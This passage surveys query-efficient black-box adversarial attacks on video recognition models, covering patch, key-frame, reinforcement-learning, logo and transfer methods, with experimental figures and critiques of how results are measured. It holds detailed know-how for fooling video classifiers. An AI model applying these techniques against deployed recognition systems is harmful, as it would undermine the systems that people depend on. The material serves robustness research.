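STDE (spatial-temporal differential evolution), from Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023), pastes rectangles from a clip of the target class over the original clip, without estimating a gradient. To get a surfing clip labelled "billiards", the attacker covers part of some surfing frames with the matching part of a billiards clip.

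Four coordinates describe the rectangle in each frame, and an on/off switch determines whether the frame gets a patch. The attack therefore has 80 parameters for a 16-frame clip, which contains 602,112 pixel values at 112 × 112 resolution. The billiards clip supplies the texture, so the attacker doesn't have to search for one.

The attack keeps a population of 15 candidates that all already produce the target label. It ranks them by the area their patches cover, with a bonus for patches that overlap from frame to frame. A candidate with any other label gets an infinitely bad score. The attacker can calculate the area without a query, so each candidate needs only one query, to check its label.

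STDE makes a new candidate by adding the difference between two candidates to the best one. If the left edge of the patch is at pixel 30 in the best candidate and at 42 and 38 in the other two, the new edge is at 34. A frame keeps its patch only if it has one in the best candidate and in at least one of the other two, which tends to reduce the number of patched frames. Small random changes to the coordinates and switches then keep the search from settling too early. The new candidate replaces the worst one in the population if it ranks higher.

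Jiang, Chen and colleagues capped untargeted attacks at 10,000 queries and targeted ones at 50,000. Every attack succeeded in their main experiments. On UCF-101, the average share of the clip that the patches covered, with the average number of queries, was:

| Classifier | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| C3D | 4.06% (2,600) | 18.7% (2,700) |
| Non-local network | 0.70% (2,620) | 9.33% (2,820) |
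| TPN | 3.64% (2,730) | 9.41% (2,850) |

The number of queries varies by less than 10% while the patch area varies by a factor of 27, so the difference in difficulty appears almost entirely in the area. The 100% success rate is also uninformative on its own, because the search starts from clips that are already adversarial and the experiment sets no common limit on patch size.

Choosing frames helped most in targeted attacks. Without it, the patches on C3D covered 24.9% of the clip instead of 18.7%. Targeted attacks also needed the borrowed texture, because neither random noise nor blocks of a single colour could produce the target label.

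### A fast start or a small perturbation

Jing and colleagues compared DBA with STDE on HMDB-51 and UCF-101 clips under a cap of 30,000 queries. They also included V-BAD, which uses the classifier's scores. For each classifier, the figures below are averages over the clips on which all the attacks listed for it succeeded. The last column is the square root of the MSE.

| Classifier | Attack | Queries | MSE | Root-mean-square change (levels) |
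|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | DBA | 29,910 | 20.8 | 4.6 |
| C3D | STDE | 29,954 | 90.1 | 9.5 |
| TSN | DBA | 9,870 | 14.6 | 3.8 |
| TSN | V-BAD | 11,750 | 14.6 | 3.8 |
| TSN | STDE | 29,875 | 39.2 | 6.3 |

On C3D, both label-only attacks used nearly the whole budget, so their query counts reflect the cap and they can be compared only by MSE. On TSN, DBA matched V-BAD's perturbation with 16% fewer queries, despite receiving less information. However, V-BAD is a weak baseline at this cap. It never succeeded on C3D, where it had needed about 70,000 queries in the TenAd experiments.

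STDE reduced the perturbation faster at first. Jing and colleagues attribute DBA's slow start to the number of values it has to adjust, since it treats every pixel of every frame separately. STDE then stalled, while DBA went on reducing the perturbation, and by the end of the budget DBA had brought 1.6 to 4.3 times as many clips below an MSE of 25. STDE probably stalls because its rectangular patch can shrink only so far before the classifier stops predicting the target label, and the method can't make the patch fainter.

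Comparing the attacks by MSE favours DBA, which can alter every pixel slightly. STDE minimises the number of changed pixels and ignores how much each one changes, so it would almost certainly do better on the share of the clip left untouched. Its patches are still easy to see. In experiments by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, STDE's clips for C3D had an MSE of 120.2. If the patches covered about 4% of each clip, the root-mean-square change inside them was roughly 54 levels. A low MSE does not guarantee that a clip meets a perturbation bound, and neither does a small average change like TenAd's.

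An attacker could run STDE first and use its result as the starting clip for DBA. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) proposes a similar division for images. It makes the first large reductions without estimating a gradient, then uses methods that rely on the shape of the boundary for later refinement. On video, *Towards Decision-based Sparse Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) saves early queries by starting a label-only search from a transferred perturbation. Jing and colleagues plan to add key-frame selection to DBA's opening stage, but they have not yet measured how many queries it would save.

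## Perturbing only key frames and salient regions

Several attacks change only a few key frames, or only the regions that stand out in them, because neighbouring frames are often nearly identical and much of each frame is background. This leaves fewer values to adjust, but the attacker first has to find out which frames matter, and that can take queries too.

### The heuristic attack

*Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) brought this idea to black-box attacks on video. Its attack uses a mask to restrict Opt-attack, which searches for the shortest distance to the decision boundary. The mask is an array the size of the clip, with 1 wherever the attacker may change a value and 0 everywhere else. The attacker needs the top label and its probability, but uses the probability only to rank frames.

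The attack starts with a second clip that has a different label, or the target label in a targeted attack. It then has four steps:

1. **Rank the frames.** The attacker submits the second clip with one frame replaced by the matching frame of the original, and repeats this for every frame. If the wrong label disappears, the attack depends on that frame, which stays in the mask for good. Otherwise, the attacker notes the probability of the wrong label. The higher it is, the less the frame matters.
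2. **Drop frames.** Starting with the least important, the attacker removes frames from the mask one at a time. After each removal, the attacker checks the label and measures the distance to the boundary, which gives the average change per value. If that average is within a bound ω, the frame stays out. If it is above ω, the frame stays out only if removing it lowered the average. Wei and colleagues set ω to 3 brightness levels out of 255 for untargeted attacks and 30 for targeted ones.
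3. **Mask the regions.** A standard saliency detector, which runs on the attacker's own computer, finds the parts of each frame that stand out visually. The mask keeps 60% of the frame's area in untargeted attacks and 80% in targeted ones. In untargeted attacks this step comes first, so the ranking already uses the reduced regions.
4. **Search inside the mask.** Opt-attack's zeroth-order search starts from the difference between the two clips and changes only the masked values.

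As a made-up example, take four frames of bowling as the original and four frames of golf as the second clip. The ranking might give:

| Frame put back | Top label | Probability | Order of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | golf | 0.85 | first |
| 2 | golf | 0.55 | third |
| 3 | bowling | 0.60 | never |
| 4 | golf | 0.78 | second |

Suppose ω = 3. Removing frame 1 gives an average change of 2.4 levels, and removing frame 4 as well gives 2.9, so both frames stay out. Removing frame 2 too would give 3.6, which is above both the bound of 3 and the previous 2.9, so frame 2 goes back in. The search then runs on frames 2 and 3.

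The ranking took four queries. Dropping frames took three label checks and three distance measurements, or 63 queries if each measurement takes 20. At that rate, one pass over a 16-frame clip takes up to about 350 queries, and the attacker repeats the pass for every starting clip. One pass tests at most 16 of the 65,536 possible sets of frames, and *TenAd* criticises the method for judging frames individually instead of comparing sets.

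### Regions saved queries more reliably than frames

Wei and colleagues attacked C3D and LRCN, a CNN+LSTM classifier. Every attack succeeded. The median numbers of queries on UCF-101 were:

| Part of the clip attacked | C3D, untargeted | LRCN, untargeted | C3D, targeted | LRCN, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full clip | 17,997.5 | 12,359.5 | 207,944.5 | 445,279 |
| Key frames | 16,292 | 14,713.5 | 313,229 | 566,719 |
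| Key frames and salient regions | 12,940 | 8,421.5 | 167,217 | 399,655 |

Perturbing only key frames reduced queries by 9% in untargeted attacks on C3D but increased them by 19% on LRCN. In targeted attacks, it increased queries by 51% on C3D and 27% on LRCN. Also restricting the perturbation to salient regions brought the query count below that of perturbing the full clip in every case, with reductions across UCF-101 and HMDB-51 of 27 to 32% for untargeted attacks and 8 to 29% for targeted ones.

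The selection used about 12% of the queries in untargeted attacks and 39.75% in targeted ones. Without that share, the targeted attack on C3D would have taken roughly 189,000 queries, 9% fewer than the attack on the full clip, so the selection queries can explain the increase there. They can't fully explain the untargeted result on LRCN, where subtracting 12% still leaves about 12,900 queries. The comparison has no version that uses regions without frame selection, so the attack might do better if it skipped the ranking.

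The perturbation also grew stronger inside the mask. In untargeted attacks on C3D, the average change to a masked value rose from 4.3 levels when the whole clip was perturbed to 5.5 when only selected frames and regions were. In targeted attacks, it rose from 9.1 to 15.5. On 30 test clips, reducing the salient area from the whole frame to 20% of it cut the median query count from 16,085 to 8,770, but the average change inside the mask more than doubled and 10% of the attacks failed.

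The untargeted attack on C3D still changed the clip less overall, by an average of 3.0 levels across all values instead of 4.3. Targeted attacks often changed it more. On LRCN with HMDB-51, the overall average rose from 3.9 to 12.8 levels, while the median number of queries fell by only 8%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the salient regions of the original clip may have little to do with the target class, and that the masked search gets stuck and stops early. Stopping early also lowers the query count, so part of the reduction in targeted attacks comes from accepting a larger perturbation.

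### When a mask should save queries

First-order theory gives a rough estimate of how a mask changes the query count. Let s be the share of the squared length of the gradient g that comes from values inside the mask. If the perturbation bound ε on each value stays the same, the attacker loses the part of the gradient outside the mask. The gradient's length falls from ‖g‖ to √s‖g‖, so the number of random directions needed rises by a factor of 1/s. Since s is at most 1, no mask can save queries under this bound.

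The result changes if the limit applies to the average change over the whole clip. The attacker can then change each masked value 1/f times as much, which reduces the number of directions by a factor of f². The net factor is

$$\frac{q_{\text{mask}}}{q_{\text{full}}}=\frac{f^2}{s}.$$

If the limit applies to the total length of the perturbation, as in Opt-attack's distance, the factor is f/s. For a mask that covers half of the clip:

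| Limit on the perturbation | Random half (s = 0.5) | Well-chosen half (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value | 2 times the queries | 1.25 times |
| Total length | the same number | 0.63 times |
| Average change over the clip | 0.5 times | 0.31 times |

Papers on key frames usually report the average change across the whole video, counting untouched values as zeros. By that measure, even a random mask should reduce the number of queries, so only a comparison with random frames can show that the attacker found the right ones.

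### Training an agent before the attack

Several later methods replace the ranking with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent (here a small neural network) to make choices that earn more of a numerical reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Wang, Sha and Yang, 2021), the agent receives the difference between the original and the starting clip, restricted to the current mask, and removes one frame at a time. The reward is 1 if the clip keeps its wrong label, 0 if the removal makes it lose that label and −1 if the agent picks a frame it has already removed.

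A saliency detector again limits which regions the attack perturbs. For targeted attacks, the mask includes the salient regions of both clips, which addresses the problem Wei and colleagues noticed. Inside the mask, the attack uses Sign-OPT, the label-only search that tests each pattern with one query.

The agent first learns on other clips, which takes an average of 17,600 queries for untargeted attacks and 30,052 for targeted ones. Wang and colleagues report these figures but leave them out of their main comparison. The last column below is 17,600 divided by the saving per clip, rounded up.

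| Target, untargeted attack | Sign-OPT, full clip | With selection | Saving | Values left unchanged | Clips needed to recover the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 13,306 | 4,173 | 69% | 70% | 2 |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 4,945 | 2,202 | 55% | 55% | 7 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 4,274 | 2,637 | 38% | 64% | 11 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 4,458 | 2,704 | 39% | 68% | 11 |

In targeted attacks, the reduction in queries was 34 to 59%. These comparisons are more informative than one with Opt-attack, because much of the improvement over Opt-attack came from switching to Sign-OPT, which doesn't select frames or regions. For the untargeted attack on C3D with UCF-101, that switch accounted for about four fifths of the drop from 54,314 queries to 4,173.

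Both attacks stopped once the average change over the whole clip fell to 3 levels (9 for targeted attacks). Under such a limit, the formula f²/s predicts that a random mask would save the same share of queries as the share of values it leaves unchanged. The measured savings are close to this on UCF-101 and well below it on HMDB-51. They are not larger partly because running the trained agent still took about 40% of the queries in untargeted attacks. The formula is only approximate, and Wang and colleagues didn't test random masks of the same size, so it is unclear how much the agent's choices contributed.

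### Agents with and without feedback from the target

*Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Wei and Li, 2020) had already used an agent whose only input is the original clip. An image network extracts features from each frame, and the agent processes these features forwards and backwards through the clip to assign each frame a probability of being selected. The attack then uses NES to estimate gradients from the classifier's scores, starting from a pattern computed on an image classifier.

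The agent earns rewards for choosing frames that differ from one another and represent the clip well. Another reward depends on the size of the final perturbation and the number of queries used, so the agent can learn from the target only after a whole attack finishes. The paper doesn't state whether its query counts include all of these attacks or only the last. A variant called SVAL replaces the feedback from the target with a rule about how many frames to select, so it trains without queries.

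With a cap of 30,000 queries, untargeted attacks gave these averages, with success rates in brackets:

| Target | Opt-attack, full clip | Agent with feedback | Agent without feedback (SVAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 15,076 (74%) | 9,402 (86%) | 8,368 (83%) |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 9,033 (57%) | 6,132 (63%) | 4,132 (68%) |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 13,274 (76%) | 24,949 (98%) | 10,728 (94%) |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 18,207 (62%) | 18,868 (64%) | 10,892 (68%) |

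The agent without feedback needed fewer queries than the one with feedback on all four targets and had a higher success rate on two. Feedback reduced the average perturbation on three. The queries that each agent saved over Opt-attack do not measure the value of frame selection, because Opt-attack uses only labels while Yan and colleagues used scores. They also compared their attack with a version that had no agent, but reported only the perturbation, which the agent reduced from 6.5 levels to 1.9.

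As more frames were left unperturbed, targeted attacks started failing much sooner than untargeted ones. On ten UCF-101 clips, SVAL's untargeted attacks all succeeded with half of the frames unperturbed. Its targeted attacks all succeeded with 20% of the frames unperturbed, but only 40% of them succeeded with half unperturbed, and none did with 70% unperturbed.

*RLVS* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2025) went back to Sign-OPT and trained the agent during the attack on each clip. The agent also takes image-network features of the original frames as input, but a self-attention layer lets it compare every frame with all the others. It learns while the attacker tries out starting clips, and its rewards depend on the variety of the chosen frames, how well they represent the clip and how far the attack shifts the classifier's confidence. The training queries are therefore part of the attack itself,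 which had a cap of 15,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones.

On average across the untargeted tests, RLVS used 37.9% fewer queries than Sign-OPT on the full clip and succeeded more often. V-BAD, which changes every frame and has no selector to train, needed even fewer queries, but Song and colleagues report that it had a lower success rate and a larger perturbation.

### How much do the agents learn?

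*Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023) provides the clearest test of learned selection. Its attack, AstFocus, is designed partly to avoid the queries wasted by agents that wait for an attack to finish. One agent selects frames, and another selects a 65 × 65 pixel patch in each frame. Both receive features from an image network, and the patch agent also receives the features of the patch it chose in the previous frame.

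The agents learn after every step of the attack. Each step uses 60 queries to estimate the gradient with NES. The reward from the target comes from the query that checks the new clip's label, so training the agents requires no extra queries. The attacker can compute the other rewards offline. They favour patches that contain objects, small sets of frames, and frames that represent the clip well.

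The tests below used 20 HMDB-51 clips and untargeted attacks on C3D, repeated five times:

| Selection | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,662 | 73% |
| Frames only | 2,757 | 93% |
| Regions only | 2,670 | 88% |
| Frames and regions | 2,227 | 100% |
| Frames and regions, chosen at random | 2,632 | 87% |
| Frames and regions, with feedback from the target as the only reward | 3,780 | 77% |

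Random selection achieved 72% of the reduction in queries. The agents that learned only from the target did worse, needing slightly more queries than the attack on the full clip. Adding the reward for objects lowered their query count to 2,690, and the rewards for small and representative sets of frames accounted for the rest of the improvement. Nearly all of the benefit of training therefore seems to come from general knowledge about videos rather than from what the agents learn about the target.

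This is unsurprising given how few updates the agents get. At about 61 queries per step, an average attack ends after 37 updates, while the paper's convergence test took about 400 steps to level off. The agents have to choose among tens of thousands of sets of frames for a 16-frame clip, and far more combinations of patches.

The success of random selection also conflicts with the first-order theory. AstFocus changes each selected value by a fixed step, and the theory predicts that any mask should then raise the number of queries. Curvature may explain the conflict, since a mask reduces the noise that each step adds. The saving may be larger than the table suggests. On the full clip, 27% of attacks fail, and counting them at the main experiments' cap of 15,000 queries would alone bring the average to 4,000. The reported average of 3,662 must therefore use a lower cap or leave out failures.

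*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* also uses separate agents for frames and regions, but doesn't estimate gradients. The region agent picks a large cell of the frame, then a small patch within it. The attack adds a fixed distortion to that patch, such as noise, blur or dead pixels. Once the attack succeeds, it removes any distortion it doesn't need. The agents receive features of the current and earlier frames, and their rewards include one for motion inside the patch.

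With dead pixels, the method averaged between 203 and 2,602 queries across four classifiers and two datasets, compared with 1,138 to 4,224 for AstFocus. The AstFocus figures come from its original paper, which used a higher query cap and trained the agents afresh on each clip. The method's agents instead train first on 70% of each dataset, with part of their reward coming from queries to the target classifier. The reported averages cover only the test clips, and its paper doesn't give the number of training queries. Even at 100 queries per clip, a single pass over the UCF-101 training clips would take hundreds of thousands of queries.

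The best evidence that selecting frames and regions saves queries is the paper's comparison of its own agents. The attack took 110 queries with both agents, 136 with only the region agent and 149 with only the frame agent. The paper doesn't test randomly chosen frames and patches. Its fixed distortions also aren't held to the same bound as the gradient-based attacks, and a dead pixel can change a pixel's value by more than any small ε.

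### Choosing key frames without queries

If feedback from the target adds so little, an attacker could choose the frames offline. *QEBB* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2024) does this with k-means clustering, which sorts the 16 frames of a clip into five groups of similar frames. The attacker takes the frame nearest the centre of each group and runs Opt-attack on only the salient regions of these five frames. Selecting the frames this way uses only their pixels and needs no training.

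In untargeted attacks on C3D, QEBB averaged 349 queries on HMDB-51 and 352 on UCF-101, and every attack succeeded. The heuristic attack took 5,948 and 53,596 queries in the same experiments. Query-free selection can't explain so large a gap. About 350 queries allow at most one or two steps of Opt-attack, so QEBB must stop close to its starting direction.

The size of the perturbation supports this. Haghjooei and Rezghi report a mean perturbation of about 96 on the scale from 0 to 255. That can't be an average over all values, because QEBB changes only about 19% of them, and changing each of those by the full 255 levels would give an average of 48. If the figure is a sum over the 16 frames, as the similar figures in *TenAd* appear to be, the average is 6 levels over the whole clip and about 32 inside the mask, well above the 13 levels that ε = 0.05 allows. The heuristic attack ended with an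 equally large perturbation here, so its extra queries helped little, but neither result shows how many queries QEBB would need to reach a small bound.

*FeatureFool* (2025) uses an even simpler rule, choosing the frame with the most optical flow. It found that such frames tend to have larger gradients, which is direct evidence that a rule can find sensitive frames without using queries. This finding doesn't measure how many queries the choice would save.

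### Stylised logos

A small visible patch is another way to limit the search. In *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024) place a logo near a corner of the clip, in the same position in every frame. The attack has three stages, and the reported query counts include all of them:

1. The attacker creates five small images by changing random squares of pixels until the classifier gives each one the target label, or any wrong label in an untargeted attack.
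2. An agent chooses one of 80 logos, one of the five images as a style, and the logo's size and position. An image network then repaints the logo in the colours and textures of the chosen style.
3. If the label is still correct, the attacker changes random squares inside the logo and keeps the changes that improve the score.

The agent takes only its earlier choices as input, not the clip. Its reward combines the classifier's confidence with penalties for large logos and logos far from a corner.

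The table compares the attack with the same group's earlier version, LogoStyleFool, and with Sparse-RS, which searches for a patch at random without an agent. All the attacks use UCF-101, with a cap of 300,000 queries.

| Target | Stylised logo | LogoStyleFool | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, untargeted | 3,314 (96%) | 4,662 (94%) | 214 (98%) |
| I3D, untargeted | 3,090 (97%) | 3,955 (95%) | 934 (88%) |
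| C3D, targeted | 9,288 (65%) | 22,994 (44%) | 14,013 (57%) |
| I3D, targeted | 10,444 (55%) | 20,316 (37%) | 13,961 (53%) |

The averages evidently leave out failures, since including the 35% of attacks that reached the cap would add 105,000 queries to the average. In targeted attacks, the stylised logo needed 25 to 34% fewer queries than Sparse-RS and succeeded slightly more often. In untargeted attacks on C3D, random search needed only one-fifteenth as many queries as the logo. Which method needs fewer queries also depends on the dataset. On I3D with HMDB-51, the logo needed fewer for untargeted attacks (625 against 2,011) but more for targeted ones (11,510 against 8,217).

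For targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, the first two stages took 3,447 queries, or 37% of the total. The prepared styles appear to be worth the queries they take, since replacing them with random style images lowered the success rate from 65% to 31% and raised the average to 15,972 queries. In untargeted attacks, random styles reduced the average from 3,314 to 2,738 queries, with a slightly lower success rate of 92%. Tang and colleagues did not test the attack with a randomly placed logo, so the agent's contribution is unknown.

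## Transferred perturbations that need few queries or none

V-BAD used image classifiers only to get a starting pattern, which it then corrected with queries. Later attacks compute the whole perturbation on a substitute model and submit it unchanged, or use a few queries to check which of several perturbations works.

### From image models to video classifiers

The Image-to-Video attack (I2V) needs no video model and no action labels. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, take a network trained on ImageNet photographs and change each frame until the network's inner features no longer resemble those of the original. For frame x_i, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ_i that minimises

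$$\frac{\langle g_l(x_i+\delta_i),\,g_l(x_i)\rangle}{\|g_l(x_i+\delta_i)\|\,\|g_l(x_i)\|}\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where g_l lists the features in layer l. This is the cosine between the new features and the old. If a frame has features (4, 1) and the perturbation turns them into (1, 4), the cosine falls from 1 to 0.47.

The search starts from a uniform change of 0.01 brightness levels because at zero the cosine is at its maximum and its gradient vanishes. After 60 steps, the attacker clips the changes at ε (16 levels out of 255) and puts the frames back in order.

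Turning the image network's features away from their original direction lowers the score of the correct label, because that label's weights tend to point the same way as the features. The attack works on a video classifier only if the two networks have similar features. Wei and colleagues found some similarity in 400 Kinetics clips. They also found that the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed features fell in the video network as it fell in the image networks, with a correlation close to 1. The correlation doesn't show that it fell equally far in both.

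The six targets were SlowFast, TPN and a non-local network (NL), which links distant frames, each in a 50-layer and a 101-layer version. Wei and colleagues attacked one clip per class that all six classified correctly. The attacks were untargeted and used either ResNet-101 alone or four image models together (AlexNet, ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and VGG-16). The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Target | UCF-101, ResNet-101 | UCF-101, four models | Kinetics-400, ResNet-101 | Kinetics-400, four models |
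|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL-50 | 60.4 | 76.2 | 64.5 | 72.3 |
| NL-101 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 56.3 | 65.0 |
| SlowFast-50 | 57.4 | 62.4 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| SlowFast-101 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| TPN-50 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| TPN-101 | 61.4 | 52.5 | 87.3 | 85.8 |

The paper's headline average success rates, 65.68% on UCF-101 and 77.88% on Kinetics-400, come from using the four models together. ResNet-101 alone averaged 62% and 75%, while each of the other three alone averaged 36 to 43% and 54 to 58%. ResNet-101 probably did better because all six targets are built on three-dimensional ResNets, but the experiment has no target from another family to test this. Success on one dataset also doesn't reliably predict success on another. With all four models, TPN-101 was the hardest target on UCF-101 but the second easiest on Kinetics-400.

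These rates can be consistent with the near-zero cosine that Jiang and colleagues measured between image-model patterns and a video network's gradient, because a gradient describes only very small changes. I2V makes a large change over many steps, which probably destroys features that the video network also needs. The bound of 16 levels is generous. Gupta and colleagues report that viewers can clearly see changes of that size in their sample clips, while changes of 4 levels are nearly imperceptible.

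### Letting the label choose among perturbations

The Video Representation Attack of Gupta and colleagues works at 4 levels. Its substitute is a video classifier trained on a different dataset from the target's, with a different list of labels, so this attack also works on features. The attacker draws a random vector v_i in the substitute's feature space and removes whatever it has in common with the earlier directions:

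$$u_i=v_i-\sum_{j<i}\frac{\langle v_i,u_j\rangle}{\langle u_j,u_j\rangle}\,u_j,\qquad e_i=\frac{u_i}{\|u_i\|}.$$

If the first direction is (1, 1) and the next random vector is (1, 0), the subtraction leaves (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to the first. A single sign step then changes the clip by

$$\Delta x_i=-\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\cos(F(x),e_i)\big),$$

where F(x) stands for the substitute's features. The attacker submits the result and stops if the label is wrong. Otherwise, the attacker discards the perturbation and tries the next direction.

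In the main test, the substitute and the target were both R(2+1)D networks with 18 layers, the first trained on UCF-101 and the second on Kinetics-400:

| Queries allowed | Success rate | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 17.1% |
| 10 | 57.4% | 29.1% |
| 100 | 59.6% | 32.8% |
| 1,000 | 60.8% | 34.7% |

The success rate here counts every clip that ends up with a wrong label, including those that the target got wrong before the attack. Since the target's accuracy was 60.1%, the success rate would be 39.9% even without an attack. The deception rate corrects for this by measuring the share of correct answers lost, (A − A′)/A, where A is the accuracy on the original clips and A′ is the accuracy under attack. One query lowered the accuracy from 60.1% to 49.9%, a deception rate of 17%.

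The two measures can even rank targets differently, as the results with 100 queries show:

| Target | Accuracy before the attack | Success rate | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(2+1)D | 60.1% | 58.7% | 31.3% |
| R3D | 57.5% | 62.6% | 35.0% |
| MC3 | 58.5% | 57.2% | 26.9% |
| S3D | 43.1% | 69.5% | 29.3% |
| MViTv1 | 73.5% | 36.0% | 13.5% |
| MViTv2 | 76.6% | 30.6% | 9.4% |

S3D has the highest success rate only because it misclassified more than half of the clips before the attack. The last two rows are multiscale vision transformers, and the attack fooled them on only 9 to 14% of the clips they had classified correctly. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the greater robustness of transformers. However, the substitute was a convolutional network, and a transformer substitute might have worked better.

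### Why a thousand queries add so little

Ten perturbations fooled the target on 29% of clips, far below the 84% expected if each had an independent 17% chance of success on any clip. Clips evidently differ greatly in vulnerability, and when the first perturbation fails on a clip, the rest usually fail too. Where the first ten queries failed, the next 990 succeeded on only about 8% of clips. With a cap of 1,000 queries, failed attacks alone bring the average to more than 650 queries per correctly classified clip.

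The method also uses each label only to decide whether to stop, not to choose the next direction, so the attacker could prepare all the perturbations in advance. Making the directions perpendicular raised the deception rate from 26.8% to 29.1% with ten queries, but made no difference with a thousand. Attacking features doesn't help much on its own either, since a plain one-step attack on the substitute's labels had a deception rate of 15.7% with one query.

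Repeating the step made transfer worse. The iterative version of the plain attack reached only 10.5%, and *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (2021) found that iterative perturbations transferred much worse between video models than one-step ones. Taking many steps fits the perturbation to peculiarities of the substitute model. I2V takes 60 steps and still transfers, possibly because it attacks a middle layer, where networks have more in common, and because its bound is four times as large.

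Gupta and colleagues' experiments don't establish their claim that fewer than a dozen queries achieve fooling rates similar to those that earlier query-based methods reach with thousands. They compared their method with random perturbations and a query-based version of the one-step attack, but left out score-based attacks, which assume more access. V-BAD's untargeted attacks succeeded on nearly every clip, but with ε at about 13 levels. By the first-order rule, reducing ε to 4 levels would multiply V-BAD's queries by about ten, so a fair comparison would need the same ε for both methods.

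### How much the training data must overlap

UCF-101 shares 70 of its 101 classes with Kinetics-400, exactly or nearly. To measure how much this helped, Gupta and colleagues trained substitutes on parts of UCF-101 and allowed each attack 100 queries:

| Classes in the substitute's training data | Classes shared with the target | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 70 | 32% |
| 70 | 70 | 30% |
| 81 | 50 | 30% |
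| 61 | 30 | 25% |
| 41 | 10 | 22% |
| 31 | 0 | 16% |

Removing every shared class halves the deception rate but leaves it well above the 2% reached by random noise. Part of the drop comes from having less training data, since the substitutes with fewer shared classes mostly had fewer classes overall. The substitute with 81 classes matched the deception rate of the one with 70, although it shared 20 fewer classes with the target. On the smaller HMDB-51 dataset, adding 22 unshared classes to 29 shared ones raised the rate from 15% to 19%.

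Transferred perturbations succeed less often when the substitute's training videos differ more in content from the target's. The UCF-101 substitute fooled a Something-Something V2 classifier, which recognises what people do with objects, on 2.8% of clips with one query and 15.6% with a thousand. A thousand random perturbations fooled it on 6.0%.

### A pattern borrowed from another clip

The attack in *FeatureFool* takes its perturbation from an unrelated video. The attacker picks that video's frame with the most optical flow and runs it through C3D or I3D. A technique called guided backpropagation then finds the pixels that most strongly support the network's label, keeping only positive contributions. This gives an image, G, of the frame's salient outlines and textures. The attacker multiplies it by α = 0.4 and adds it to every frame of the clip under attack:

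$$x_{adv}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x+\alpha G).$$

Since every frame carries the same pattern, it doesn't matter which frames the target model samples. Shuffling the frames as a defence still left 62 to 66% of the clips misclassified.

With no queries, the attack succeeded on 70 to 74% of correctly classified clips from UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400 when the network that supplied the pattern had the same architecture and training data as the target. Success was 64 to 68% with a different architecture and 64 to 70% with a different training dataset. No test changed both, although an attacker who knew nothing about the target would have to.

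The size of the perturbation is unclear. The paper gives no value for ε, and with α = 0.4 a single pixel value could rise by as much as 102 levels. The reported signal-to-noise ratios of 28.6 to 30.2 decibels imply a root-mean-square change of 8 to 10 levels, but they conflict with the results for stronger patterns. Doubling α can lower the ratio by at most 6 decibels, yet the paper reports a fall of 11 for C3D on UCF-101, from 29.0 to 17.9. If 17.9 is right, the root-mean-square change at α = 0.4 was at least 16 levels.

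The attack's success depends heavily on its strength, α. On the same dataset, it fooled the same network on 27% of clips at α = 0.1 and 96% at α = 1. An attacker who made no queries would have to choose α by testing on a substitute model.

Choosing a random frame instead of the one with the most movement still gave a success rate of 53 to 62%, so most of the effect doesn't depend on frame selection. The obvious control would overlay an ordinary picture of equal strength. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) offers a rough substitute. Random flicker, which shifted the colour of each whole frame by up to 13 levels, fooled four classifiers on 5 to 17% of clips. Random changes in brightness are therefore unlikely to explain a 70% success rate. But flicker has no outlines, so this result doesn't rule out the effect of a superimposed picture.

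### Attacking a backbone that the target contains

Many developers now build on a video foundation model instead of training a model from scratch. A foundation model is a large network that someone else has trained on broad data and published, and developers add layers to it for their own task. The published part, or backbone, can serve as the substitute.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe their Transferable Video Attack in *From Pretrain to Pain*, presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026. The attacker changes the clip to maximise the distance between its original and new features, the confusion between each frame's features and those of other frames, and the difference between neighbouring frames. Each pixel value can change by at most 8 levels. The attack needs no queries, labels or training data from the target's task.

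One test used four action detectors, which find when an action starts and ends in a long video. All four used VideoMAE, the network on which Lu and colleagues computed the perturbations. AdaTAD fine-tuned it, while the other three kept it frozen. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision on the THUMOS14 dataset. This score combines label and timing accuracy, and 100 is perfect. The simpler attack only increases the distance between features, using momentum to steady its steps.

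| Detector | No attack | Simpler attack | Transferable Video Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | 50.4 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| TriDet | 49.9 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| DyFaDet | 49.9 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| AdaTAD | 53.2 | 19.2 | 4.1 |

Most of the damage comes from the attacker's access to the backbone, since even the simpler attack removes more than 85% of the frozen detectors' precision. The attacker already has most of each of these three detectors, so only the added layers are black-box. Fine-tuning made AdaTAD only slightly more robust. Among the attack's additions, the comparison between frames accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The term for neighbouring frames lowered the average score only from 1.4 to 1.2.

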